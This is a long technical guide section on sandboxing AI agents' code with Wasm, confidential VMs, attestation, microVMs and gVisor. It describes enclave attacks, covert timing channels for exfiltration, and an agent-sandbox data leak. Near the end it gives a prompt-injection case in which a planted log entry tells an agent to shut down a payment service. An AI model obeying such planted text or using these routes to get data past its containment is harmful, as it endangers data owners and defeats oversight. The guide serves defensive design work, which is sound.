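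Hyperlight Wasm, a version of Microsoft's Hyperlight, guards against flaws in the runtime, the main weakness of Wasm, by running Wasmtime inside a very small virtual machine. The virtual machine has no operating system and no disk or network devices, and Microsoft reports that it starts in one to two milliseconds. A script that exploits a compiler bug then controls only the virtual machine and needs a second flaw to reach the host. Host functions still run outside both layers, so a function that accepts any SQL query exposes as much data as it does under Wasmtime alone.

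## Running scripts in trusted enclaves

Process sandboxes, microVMs and WebAssembly don't protect data from the machine's operator. If the support company rents its server, an administrator at the cloud firm can copy the server's memory while a script is counting complaints. An enclave is meant to prevent this by using hardware to protect its memory from the operator.

An enclave doesn't restrict the script, which can still read and print every record the runner gives it. A company that runs scripts on its own hardware and trusts its administrators therefore gains little from an enclave.

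### Kinds of enclave

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of the memory of a single process. Code in an SGX enclave can't use privileged instructions, so it has to rely on the untrusted operating system for system calls, as *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) explains. This makes Python awkward to move into SGX, because the interpreter makes many system calls and their results can't be trusted.

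A *confidential virtual machine* protects a whole virtual machine, including its kernel. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Ordinary Linux, Python and pandas can run in one without changes, but the trusted computing base is larger because it includes the guest's kernel and everything else that could take over the machine from inside.

With AWS Nitro Enclaves, a customer instead splits off part of a rented server's processor and memory as a second virtual machine, which has no disk and no network, only a local channel to the server it came from. This keeps data away from the customer's own administrators. But the customer must still trust AWS, which builds the hardware and hypervisor that enforce the separation and signs the attestation.

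| Enclave | What it protects | Whom the data owner still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | Intel, the code in the enclave, and whoever can touch the machine |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel, everything privileged in the guest, and whoever can touch the machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD, everything privileged in the guest, and whoever can touch the machine |
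| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's server | AWS, and the code in the enclave |

Nitro Enclaves fit well if the support company worries about its own staff but trusts AWS. If it worries about the cloud provider's administrators, it needs one of the other three.

SEV-SNP shows how the protection works. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe it for Confidential.ai, a company that develops attestation software:

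1. A small separate processor on the AMD chip creates a random encryption key for each virtual machine. The hypervisor never receives it.
2. The memory controller encrypts data on its way from the chip to memory and decrypts it on the way back.
3. The processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. If the hypervisor swaps pages or puts back old contents, the guest gets an error instead of false data.
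4. When the virtual machine pauses, the processor encrypts its registers, which may hold pieces of records.

This covers memory only. The runner has to encrypt anything it writes to disk or sends over the network, because the operator controls both.

### Attestation and key release

Encrypted memory does not protect the records if the operator starts a different runner that sends them to himself. *Attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which code an enclave started with. The support company can keep the snapshot encrypted and release the key only if the attestation shows a runner it has approved.

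On SEV-SNP, the exchange goes like this:

1. The company builds the runner's virtual machine and calculates its expected *measurement*, a hash of everything in memory at the start.
2. It encrypts the snapshot and uploads it with the virtual machine.
3. The operator starts the machine, and the AMD chip measures it while loading it.
4. The runner creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. The company sends it a *nonce*, a random number for one use.
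5. The runner asks the chip for a report and supplies hashes of the nonce and the public key. The chip adds the measurement and signs the report.
6. The company checks the report. If everything matches, it encrypts the snapshot's key with the runner's public key and sends it.

The last step runs on the company's own computer and might look like this:

```python
def release_key(report, nonce, public_key):
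    check_signature(report, AMD_ROOT)   # and revoked certificates
    if (report.measurement != APPROVED_RUNNER
            or report.debug_allowed
            or not firmware_recent(report)
            or report.chip_id not in KNOWN_CHIPS
            or report.data != sha256(nonce) + sha256(public_key)):
        raise PermissionError("wrong runner or machine")
    return encrypt_for(public_key, SNAPSHOT_KEY)
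```

Each check blocks a different attack. Without the hash of the public key, the operator could forward the real runner's report with his own public key, and the company would send him the snapshot's key. Without the nonce, he could reuse an old report. If the virtual machine allows debugging, the hypervisor can read its memory. The report has 64 bytes for the guest's own data, exactly enough for two 32-byte hashes.

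`AMD_ROOT` should be a copy of AMD's root key that the company already holds. Asad and colleagues warn that if the company downloads the key at each check, an attacker on the network could send it a fake one.

The measurement depends on every page of memory and on the order in which the chip loads them. For each page, the chip calculates a new value from the previous one:

*d*ₙ = SHA-384(*d*ₙ₋₁, hash of page *n*, its address, its type, its permissions)

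Changing one byte anywhere in the image changes the final value, so the company must be able to build the same image byte for byte. Even a different timestamp in one program file makes a harmless image fail the check.

Cloud firms also offer to release keys automatically. For example, a customer can set AWS's key service to decrypt a key only for a Nitro enclave with a particular measurement. This is convenient, but a company that distrusts its cloud firm shouldn't rely on that firm's key service to check the measurement. It can run the check on its own premises instead.

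### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement normally covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later. If Python and its libraries are on an ordinary disk, the operator can replace them without changing the attestation report.

The usual remedy is to put a hash of the whole disk image on the kernel's command line. The chip then measures the hash, and the kernel checks each block of the disk against it while reading. If every snapshot uses the same key, the operator can supply last month's snapshot instead of today's, so the company should create a new key for each one.

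Even a complete measurement identifies the code but does not show that it works correctly. If the approved runner has a bug, the chip will still sign a report for it. The report also describes the guest only as it was at launch. If a script later takes over the guest's kernel, it can read the runner's private key and the snapshot's key, and a new report would still show the approved measurement.

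### Approving a runner for scripts nobody has written

Attestation works best when the owner can inspect all the code in advance. The agent writes its scripts after the machine has started, often in response to earlier results, so no measurement can include them. The support company has to approve the rules the runner follows when it accepts and runs a script instead.

Those rules should state:

- whose scripts the runner accepts
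- which snapshot they can read, identified by its hash
- the sandbox settings, with no network access
- the budgets and the permitted output
- who receives the output, and under which encryption key

Before accepting a script, the runner must require a signature or login that the operator can't supply. Otherwise, the operator could send a script that prints the records, and the enclave would run it.

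If the company builds the rules into the image, the measurement covers them, but every change needs a new image and a new approval. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organisations that want to compute on each other's data without trusting each other. The system keeps the rules in a separate file, called a manifest, which lists the participants, the programs, the data each program may read, and who gets which output.

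A control program in the virtual machine accepts one manifest and rejects any later one until the machine restarts. It signs the manifest with a key whose hash is in the attestation report, so each participant can check both the machine and the manifest's rules before sending anything. When a participant submits a program, the control program quarantines it, then deletes it if the host functions it requests don't match the manifest.

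That check suits Wasm modules, which list the functions they need. A Python script has no such list and can use any function available to its interpreter. The support company would therefore apply the check to the interpreter and treat each script as input to the interpreter.

An older idea is to check the code itself. According to *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023), the Deflection system adds security checks to a program outside the enclave, and a small trusted verifier inside confirms that they are there. The owner therefore has to trust less of the toolchain. This method is harder to apply to Python, because what a line does is determined only when it runs.

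The runner can also log each script:

```json
{"run": 17, "snapshot": "2026-10-07", "script": "sha256:9f2c...",
 "output": "sha256:41ab...", "bytes": 812, "previous": "sha256:c07e..."}
```

The `previous` field holds the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without leaving a mismatch. The operator could still cut entries off the end. To prevent this, the runner can send each entry to the company and wait for confirmation before it releases the output. The runner should encrypt the entries, because anyone who can read them can guess a short output such as "yes" and compare its hash with the one in the entry.

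A log doesn't prevent a leak. The company has to keep the scripts themselves to investigate a leak later, because a hash doesn't show what a script did. The company can then use the log to prove which scripts ran, on which snapshot and in what order.

### A confined script inside an enclave

If a script can take over the enclave, the attestation is worthless, so the script needs its own sandbox inside the enclave. The 2025 survey *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* describes this combination of enclave and sandbox as a two-way sandbox, in which the hardware protects the application from the host, and the software sandbox protects the enclave and the host from the application.

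Ryoan, a sandbox that Hunt, Zhu and colleagues published in 2016, was an early example. It addressed services, such as genetic analysis, that process a customer's private data with code the provider wants to keep secret. The customer can't inspect the code. *Chiron* (2018), which describes a later system built on Ryoan, explains that the customer trusts the sandbox instead. The SGX hardware attests to Ryoan, and Ryoan attests to the code it runs.

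Ryoan adapts Native Client, a Google sandbox for compiled programs, to run inside SGX. Several services can work on one request in sequence, passing data only along connections fixed in advance. After each request, Ryoan resets the sandboxes so that no service can store one customer's data and reveal it during another's request.

Ryoan processes a single user's data for that user, who is entitled to see the answer. The support company has a similar problem, but its answers go to an agent whose model belongs to another company, so confining the script isn't enough.

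AccTEE (2019) runs a WebAssembly runtime inside an SGX enclave and counts the instructions a program executes, so that cloud customers can be billed for them. Because the count comes from inside the enclave, the provider and the customer can both rely on it, even though the provider has a reason to overstate the work and the customer has a reason to understate it. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* criticises two of AccTEE's design choices. AccTEE handles input and output through custom JavaScript, which is slow, and it compiles programs to WebAssembly with Emscripten, which can trigger system calls.

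*Twine* (2021) uses WASI, Wasm's standard set of host functions, to connect an SGX enclave to the untrusted operating system. The open-source project Enarx ran Wasm programs on Intel and AMD hardware, but the company behind it closed in 2023. Thijsman and colleagues report that Enarx has had little maintenance since then and consider it impractical to use today.

Thijsman and colleagues' system runs Wasm inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. They argue that it is stricter than Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a commercial service for joint analysis. They say the Microsoft service controls what leaves the clean room but not how data moves between programs inside it, and that participants can vote to change the rules. They have a patent application pending on their design, so their comparison with a rival calls for some caution.

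They acknowledge that the manifest controls which outputs exist and who gets them, but not what a program writes into them, so a malicious program can encode secrets in a permitted output. They suggest adding filters between the programs and the outputs, which would face the same difficulties as any other output filter. Their prototype also lacks encrypted connections and doesn't verify who submits a program, so it isn't safe to use on real records as it stands.

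### What the host still controls

The hypervisor controls when an SEV-SNP guest runs, supplies its memory, carries its network and disk traffic, and can pause, restart or end it at any time. AMD does not guarantee availability, because no chip can prevent the operator from switching off the power.

These powers affect the budgets in different ways:

| Budget | What the operator can do | Can the data owner rely on it? |
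|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Block the output | Yes, because the runner enforces it inside |
| Instruction count | Stop the script | Yes, if a Wasm runtime inside does the counting |
| Memory maximum | Supply less memory | Yes as a maximum, no as a guaranteed amount |
| CPU time | Interrupt the guest, which may count the lost time as used | Only roughly |
| Wall-clock time | Pause the guest or supply a false time | Only with a clock that the hypervisor can't change |
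| Runs per session | Restart the runner so that it counts from zero | Only if the count is kept elsewhere |

Limits on the resources a script may use generally hold in an enclave, but the script may not get the resources it was promised. If it is paused, for example, it may time out, and the run then fails without disclosing anything.

A false clock can do more damage if the runner allows each analyst a certain number of scripts per day, because the operator can move the date forward and renew the allowance. Recent AMD processors offer a protected time source, but it measures elapsed time, not the date. The runner should get the date in a signed message from the company.

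Restarts are the most serious problem for privacy budgets. Suppose the runner adds noise to its answers and records on an encrypted disk how much ε it has used. The operator can't read the record, but he can restore yesterday's copy of the disk and restart the machine. The runner then has yesterday's budget again, and anyone who can submit questions can use it a second time. The support company should keep the count on its own computer and have the runner request authorization from that computer before each script.

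The operator can also see from outside when the enclave is busy, how much data it sends and which encrypted disk blocks it reads. A hostile script could signal to him by computing hard for a second to send a one and resting for a second to send a zero. In 90 seconds it could reveal 90 bits, enough for one 16-digit account number, without printing anything. Thijsman and colleagues leave defences against such timing signals to future work. The risk seems small for the support company, because the operator would need help from whoever influenced the script.

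Shared parts of the processor, such as caches, can also leak information to the host. On older AMD chips, the hypervisor could learn about a guest's data by watching how the encrypted memory changed. Newer chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which can hide even the encrypted contents from the hypervisor. The operator must turn it on, and the attestation report shows whether it is on.

### The physical attacks of 2025

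In autumn 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks on enclaves, all of which require someone to attach a cheap device to the server's memory. KU Leuven, which helped develop Battering RAM, says the device for that attack costs less than 50 euros. WireTap used a device built from second-hand electronics to extract an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000.

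TEE.fail works on newer servers with DDR5 memory, while the other attacks need the older DDR4. It costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker must also control the server's operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a server's operator already has that control.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of the device | Broken guarantee |
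|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The motherboard of a DDR4 server | Under 50 euros | On SGX, nobody outside can read or change memory. On SEV-SNP, the measurement shows what is running. |
| WireTap | The memory of a DDR4 server | Up to about $1,000 | On SGX, only genuine enclaves can produce valid reports. |
| TEE.fail | The memory of a DDR5 server, and its kernel | Under $1,000 | On Intel, only genuine enclaves can produce valid reports. On AMD, keys in use inside the guest stay secret. |

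The difference between Intel and AMD in the last row matters less than it seems. Thijsman and colleagues point out that AMD's chip signs its reports in a separate component, which TEE.fail doesn't break. But the runner uses its own private key inside the guest to receive the snapshot's key, so an attacker who obtains that private key can decrypt the snapshot.

Intel and AMD both say they don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. Intel doesn't plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation.

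This position is consistent with the published designs, but it undermines a common reason for buying an enclave, which is that the data owner distrusts the cloud firm. That firm normally also houses the server. Asad and colleagues say that the design treats the firm as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but relies on it not to tamper with the hardware. An enclave therefore protects the support company well against a hacker who has broken into the cloud firm's systems, or an administrator working remotely. It protects much less against a cloud firm that decides as an organisation to read the records, or that a government orders to do so.

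Stolen attestation keys are another risk. An attacker can extract a key from a server he has bought and use it to sign false reports anywhere. If the support company accepts reports from any genuine chip, it will accept his false ones. `release_key` therefore checks the chip's identity against a list of the cloud firm's machines. Intel says a cloud firm can show which Intel servers it controls by identifying the platform certificates it holds during attestation. Some cloud firms use a type of AMD key that hides the chip's identity, which makes the check impossible.

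Intel says that an integrity mode on its newer server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's firmware now checks at startup for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, and includes the result in the attestation report. That check doesn't catch Battering RAM, because the device used in the attack behaves normally until the server has started.

### Forged reports without physical access

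The most important development in 2026 is an attack that needs no hardware device. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, show that someone with full control of a server's software and firmware can extract the secret from which AMD EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. The attacker can then forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version, including the newest.

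AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Asad and colleagues likewise note that AMD had patched the first step. But Shen and Qin assume a hostile operator, which SEV-SNP is designed to protect against, and such an operator can reinstall the old firmware. Requiring a recent version in `release_key` doesn't help either, because a forged report can show any version.

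A company that distrusts its operator should therefore refuse reports from Milan processors. It can do this reliably because AMD uses a separate certificate for each processor family. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, so their result doesn't show whether later generations are vulnerable.

They also list several software attacks on SEV-SNP from the past few years, most of which AMD has fixed with firmware or microcode updates. One attack from 2025 let a hostile host run its own code in the guest's kernel through hardware settings that the measurement doesn't cover. An owner who relies on enclaves has to follow AMD's or Intel's security notices and raise the minimum firmware version after each relevant fix.

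### Measured overheads

Thijsman and colleagues timed the same programs in an ordinary virtual machine and a confidential one, each with and without Wasm. The table shows the extra time compared with native code in the ordinary machine.

| Task | SEV-SNP only | Wasm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 0.8 percent | 5.4 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Scanning a whole SQLite table in memory | About 3 percent | About 50 percent | About 50 percent |
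| Inserting and looking up single rows | About 3 percent | About 100 percent | About 100 percent |
| Recognising digits with a small model | 20 percent | 12 percent | 14 percent |

Wasm slows database work far more than the encryption does. The extra time comes from jumping around in memory. Wasm read memory in order as fast as native code did, but took about 13 times as long to follow scattered pointers through a large block.

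Oddly, in the last row, the digit model ran faster with both layers than with SEV-SNP alone. Thijsman and colleagues conclude that the overheads of the two layers don't simply add up. That is true of this test, but one small model is weak evidence that it holds elsewhere.

Going by these figures, a 40-second script run without Wasm would take 41 to 48 seconds in a confidential virtual machine, well within the 90-second limit. But all the tests kept their data in memory. The support company's scripts read a large snapshot from disk, and confidential machines slow down most on disk traffic, because the guest has to copy data between its encrypted memory and buffers it shares with the host. Decrypting the snapshot also takes time. The company should measure a full scan before it sets its limits.

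An attestation report takes about 4.4 milliseconds, and the chip produces only one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests waits 44 milliseconds. That delay is negligible once per session. One report for the runner is enough. If the company ran a separate sandbox for each of 1.1 million customers and requested a report for each, the reports alone would take about 80 minutes.

Evidence on the older systems is weaker. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) reports that Ryoan doubled the running time on genetic data, but Ryoan's developers had to emulate some of the SGX instructions they needed, so the slowdown on real hardware may differ.

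Fully homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting it, which would avoid trusting the chip, but it is still far too slow for this work. Thijsman and colleagues describe it as about 100,000 times slower than their system on a small matrix, although the percentage in their table works out to roughly 4,200 times slower than native code. Even at the lower figure, a 40-second script would take almost two days.

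### When the model is outside the enclave

The enclave doesn't protect output after it leaves. The runner can encrypt a table of complaints before sending it to the agent, but the agent has to decrypt it for the model. The support company could therefore keep its records from the cloud firm while the model provider holds parts of them in ordinary memory and perhaps in its logs.

The company can close this gap by running an open model on its own machines, or inside the same enclave if the model is small enough. The other option is *confidential inference*, in which the provider runs the model in an enclave and the customer sends text only after checking the enclave's attestation.

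Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP don't cover by themselves. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100 have a confidential mode, in which the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU also signs its own attestation report, which the customer has to check along with the virtual machine's. Encrypting the traffic between the two chips takes time, so the slowdown depends on how much data moves between them.

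Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Its servers use Apple's own chips and are designed to keep nothing from a request after answering it. Apple publishes the servers' software in a public log, and a device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears there. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar service that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips.

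In both services, one company designs the AI chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so attestation can't remove the need to trust that company. Apple's public log still makes a secret change riskier, because Apple would have to publish the altered software where outside researchers could find it. Both services began with features for personal devices, and a business that wants to analyse its own records needs a service with terms and attestation it can check.

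The support company should ask a provider of confidential inference what the measured software does with the text. An enclave running a program that saves every prompt will still produce a valid attestation. The provider therefore has to let customers or independent auditors inspect the software and compare it with the measurement. The company also has to find out where the agent's loop runs, because the loop keeps the whole conversation. If the loop runs on an ordinary server at the provider, the enclave around the model protects very little.

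The physical attacks also apply here. The Hacker News reports that TEE.fail used stolen attestation keys to make AI workloads pass NVIDIA's checks while running without any protection. A customer who relied on those checks would have sent its text to a machine whose operator could read it.

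## Choosing and combining the layers

The choice of isolation layer depends mainly on whom the support company distrusts and which libraries its scripts need. The startup times in the table exclude loading Python's data libraries, which often takes longer than starting the sandbox.

| | Process sandbox | gVisor | MicroVM | Wasm | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it keeps out | The script, from the host | The script, from the host | The script, from the host | The script, from the host | The operator, from the data |
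| What the owner must trust | The host's kernel and the sandbox settings | The Sentry and the host calls it makes | Firecracker or similar software, KVM, the processor | The compiler, the runtime, every host function | The chip maker, the guest's kernel, the runner, whoever can touch the server |
| Python data libraries | All | Nearly all | All | Few, usually within 4 GiB | All, in a confidential virtual machine |
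| Startup | About 5 ms, or 250 ms for a Docker container | About 0.3 s from a memory snapshot | From about 0.1 s | Microseconds to milliseconds, plus Python's own start | A full virtual machine boot |
| Slowdown | Almost none | Slower system calls | Little, but more memory | About 50 percent in older browser tests | 1 to 20 percent in memory, more on disk |
| Who enforces budgets | Host kernel and runner | Host kernel and runner | Hypervisor, host kernel and runner | Wasm runtime, and the runner for host functions | The runner inside, and the owner's computer for run counts |
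| What still leaks | Printed records, many details of the host | Printed records, a few details of the host | Printed records | Printed records | Printed records, and timing that the operator can watch |

The microVM startup figure is a best case. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* gives 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, but says this usually covers only Firecracker and the guest's boot. Software that prepares storage and networking adds to that time.

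In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran 28 probes inside five sandbox products. A product built on ordinary containers revealed ten facts about the host, including its kernel version and the serial numbers of its disks. gVisor revealed two, and three microVM products revealed one between them. These facts don't expose any customer records, but a kernel version helps a hostile script choose an attack.

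### A decision procedure

The company can answer these questions in order:

1. May the model provider read what scripts print? If not, the company needs its own model, confidential inference, or trusted code that releases only safe results. Isolation doesn't help with this.
2. Does the data owner distrust the machine's operator? If so, the runner and scripts go into an enclave, and the remaining questions decide what goes inside it.
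3. Do customers who don't trust each other share the machine? If so, each script needs its own microVM, or gVisor where microVMs can't run.
4. What would a script gain by escaping? A process sandbox may be enough on a machine that holds only the snapshot. If the machine also holds passwords or the raw records, the company should use gVisor or a microVM.
5. Could a few host functions answer the analysts' questions? If so, Wasm is an option, and it can limit a script to certain columns. If scripts need pandas, it probably isn't.
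6. Can the machine run the chosen layer, and who will install its updates?

The answer to the last question can change the earlier answers. Willison had an agent test a microVM tool inside Anthropic's hosted coding environment, but the tool wouldn't start because the environment was itself a Firecracker guest and couldn't run another virtual machine inside it. On Linux, a missing `/dev/kvm` file is a sign of this problem, so the company should check for it before committing to a server.

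Cloud services also differ in the isolation they offer. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares the three largest providers' versions of Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Google offers gVisor ready-made, and Microsoft offers Kata, which puts containers in small virtual machines. Amazon offered neither in late 2026, so its customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

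### How long an environment should live

Running each script in a fresh environment prevents it from leaving altered files or background processes for the next one. Keeping the environment open lets the agent load a table once and use it in later scripts, but anything a hostile script changed also remains for those scripts. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate sandbox for each session, because a sandbox kept after a user's session ends can carry contamination into the next user's work.

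The cost of fresh environments depends mostly on how the libraries get into them. *Readie* reports total startup times for 1,535 data-science scripts, each in a new gVisor sandbox. Dividing those totals gives an average per script, from which the cost of a 200-script session follows:

| How the libraries get there | Average per script | 200 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Install them at every start | 17 s | 57 minutes |
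| Import them from one large image | 4.9 s | 16 minutes |
| Restore a memory snapshot with most of them loaded | 0.8 s | 2.6 minutes |

Installing libraries at every start would also require network access, which the support company blocks. The company therefore has to include every library in advance, and an agent's first script doesn't reliably show which ones it will need. In 30.8 percent of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first step.

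To save more time, the company should compile the Python libraries when it builds the file tree. Python translates a library into bytecode, an intermediate form, and normally stores the result for next time. It can't store anything in a read-only file tree, so every fresh sandbox would repeat the work. In *Readie*'s tests, importing one large library took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds without stored bytecode and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds with it.

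Keeping a pool of idle, running containers also helps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds for a new Docker container and about 50 for one from a pool. Over 200 scripts, the pool would save 30 to 90 seconds. Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs are disproportionate for a Python run of 50 milliseconds. That matters for very short scripts, but much less for scripts that read gigabytes.

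Saving a sandbox's state between scripts can cost more than leaving the sandbox running. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) applied AWS's microVM prices to recorded agent sessions. Shutting the sandbox down after every tool call cut its running cost by 65 percent, but the charges for saving and restoring its state raised the total to 4.9 times that of a sandbox left running. The support company doesn't need to save state repeatedly, because its scripts keep nothing and each can start from the same clean copy.

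### Three configurations

The table sets out three versions of the support company's system.

| | Own records on its own machine | Many customers on shared machines | An operator the owner distrusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounts | Read-only snapshot, 1 GB of scratch space in memory | One customer's snapshot as a read-only virtual disk, a 1 GB scratch disk | Encrypted snapshot that the runner unlocks after attestation and mounts read-only, 1 GB of scratch space in protected memory |
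| Network | None for scripts, and a separate firewall around the machine | No network card in the microVM | None for scripts, and one encrypted link from the runner to the owner |
| Budgets | Per script: 90 seconds, one core, 4 GB, 64 processes. Per session: 200 scripts, two at a time, one hour in total | The same, plus a limit on each customer's scripts across all sessions | The same, but the owner's computer authorises and counts each script |
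| Output rule | 4,000 bytes per script and 40,000 per session, with codes for account numbers | The same limits, with results going only to that customer's agent | Tables of at most 20 rows, encrypted for the owner |
| Isolation layer | Bubblewrap with seccomp and Landlock | Firecracker microVM | Confidential virtual machine with bubblewrap inside |
| Lifetime | One script | One script | One session for the enclave, one script for the sandbox |
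| Startup over 200 scripts | About 5 minutes | About 2.6 minutes | About 6 minutes |

**Own machine.** Starting 200 process sandboxes takes about one second, and loading their libraries takes another five minutes if each script needs 1.5 seconds. The company should keep the raw records and the list matching codes to account numbers on another machine. A script that took over the kernel could still ignore the output cap, but the firewall would limit where it could send the snapshot.

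If that risk is too high, the company can run the same scripts in gVisor. Cardoso recommends a hardened container or gVisor for running partly trusted code on one's own machines. He advises treating agents' code as partly trusted at best, because text from outsiders can influence it.

**Shared machines.** Suppose the support company sells its tool to other firms. An attacker would then gain more from a script that escapes, because the machine also holds other firms' records. Each script therefore runs in its own microVM, which starts from a memory snapshot made before any customer's data was loaded. A control group on the host limits the whole microVM to slightly more than 4 GB of memory.

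The startup estimate uses *Readie*'s average for gVisor. A restored microVM should start about as fast, but the operator needs to measure startup time on the service itself. The operator should also avoid running two customers' scripts on the same processor core at once, because data can leak through shared caches.

**Distrusted operator.** The company rents a server from a cloud firm whose administrators it doesn't trust. The estimate assumes one minute to boot the enclave, check its attestation and unlock the snapshot, plus five minutes for the 200 process sandboxes and their libraries. Booting a new enclave for every script would alone take more than three hours.

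An owner this cautious probably won't want to send free text to a model provider either, so the runner returns only small tables. These go first to the owner's computer, which can pass them to a model on the owner's hardware. A hostile script can still hide data in the numbers, so sending the tables to an outside model would require the stricter controls for counts.

### Which layer goes inside which

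The layer that restricts the script belongs closest to it, with anything secret outside that layer.

When Wasm runs inside a microVM, the host functions should run there too, and read only the snapshot mounted there. If a host function runs outside with the database password, a flaw in it gives the script a way past both layers. This combination suits small, fixed tools better than analysis with pandas, because the microVM doesn't make more libraries work in Wasm.

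When a process sandbox runs inside an enclave, the runner holds the snapshot's key inside the enclave but outside the sandbox, where neither the script nor the operator can reach it. If an SGX enclave ran inside a sandboxed process instead, the script and the key would be together in the enclave. The sandbox would still protect the host from the script, but nothing would protect the key from the script.

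Some layers don't combine as expected. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor silently discards the settings for AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may access. They also found that Daytona, the container product in their comparison, starts containers in privileged mode. An operator can't add five of the seven Linux protections they examined without changing Daytona's source code, mainly because of this mode. The company should therefore inspect the running process to see which protections are active.

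The check should also inspect every thread. In arrakis, a microVM product, 32 of 33 threads had a seccomp filter but the main thread did not, so checking only the main thread would have missed the filters on the others.

### When two layers fail together

Suppose a hostile script has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking out of Wasm and a 1 in 100 chance of breaking out of the microVM around it. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. In general, the chance is

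P(both fail) = P(Wasm fails) × P(microVM fails, given that Wasm has failed)

The second factor equals 1 in 100 only if a failure of Wasm says nothing about the microVM. A shared weakness changes the result. Let *c* be the chance that a flawed host function or proxy lets the script bypass both layers, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each layer fails separately:

P(data escapes) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*

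If *c* is 1 in 200, the total is about 0.0051, or 51 times the figure for independent layers. Making both layers ten times stronger would lower the total by only 2 percent, while removing the shared weakness would lower it to 1 in 10,000. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the formula shows why adding a third isolation layer may help less than removing a proxy.

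Claude Cowork's approved-domain leak was a failure of this kind, since the files left through a permitted connection while the virtual machine stayed intact. A shared kernel is another common weakness, because one flaw in it can defeat every layer of a process sandbox. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine, but only two would still work if an agent gained administrator rights inside it, because the guest operating system enforces the other four.

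Separate programs can also share a mistake. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that reads a planted log entry containing an instruction to shut down a payment service. A gateway between the agent and its tools rejects the command, and if someone has misconfigured the gateway, the Kubernetes server rejects it instead. He counts these as two of three independent enforcement points. They run in different places, but if one team writes the rules for both, a case it forgets in one is likely to be missing from the other. The layers also face the same attacker, and an agent skilled enough to find a flaw in one layer is more likely than most to find one in the next.

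### Stronger boundaries or better policy

People who build sandboxes disagree about where to spend effort. Cardoso holds that even the most carefully configured containers aren't enough for hostile code, because they share the host's kernel. Rashie also calls Docker inadequate for code written by agents. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says a comparison with rule-based sandboxes such as Seatbelt needs a separate study.

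Anthropic puts more weight on what developers build around the isolation boundary. The proxy it built itself failed, but the established isolation software it used did not. In two of the incidents it learned the most from, data left through a permitted path.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Cardoso says many agent sandbox failures come from excessive permissions, not kernel escapes. Anthropic uses gVisor rather than ordinary containers for code on its own servers, so its experience is good evidence that strong boundaries can hold, but much weaker evidence that a shared kernel is safe for hostile code. Its account also wouldn't include an escape that nobody noticed.

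Published flaws partly support Cardoso. In the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four in Docker's runc, all of which could let a container affect the host. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker had two that crossed the boundary to the host, although nobody had published a complete takeover using either.

These counts don't settle whether gVisor or a microVM is safer, because they also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. libkrun, another microVM engine, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public program of automated testing for it, so they treat its safety as unmeasured.

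Their results on updates complicate the case for stronger boundaries. The developers of runc and the microVM engines nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but some products didn't adopt the fixes. arrakis was still using a version of its microVM engine from 471 days earlier and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. Daytona, which had the weakest boundary of the five, had all the recent runc fixes. A small team that installs a microVM and doesn't update it may be worse off than one that keeps its container runtime up to date.

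Cardoso would have a small team first move its scripts off the shared kernel, preferably to a service that someone else patches. Anthropic's view is that the team should adopt established isolation software and spend most of its time reviewing its own runner, snapshot job and output rules. The support company can do much of both, because gVisor works with Docker and needs little new code. If it blocks the network completely, it also doesn't have to write a proxy. A service with many customers has less choice and should prioritize the isolation boundary, because one escape could expose all its customers.

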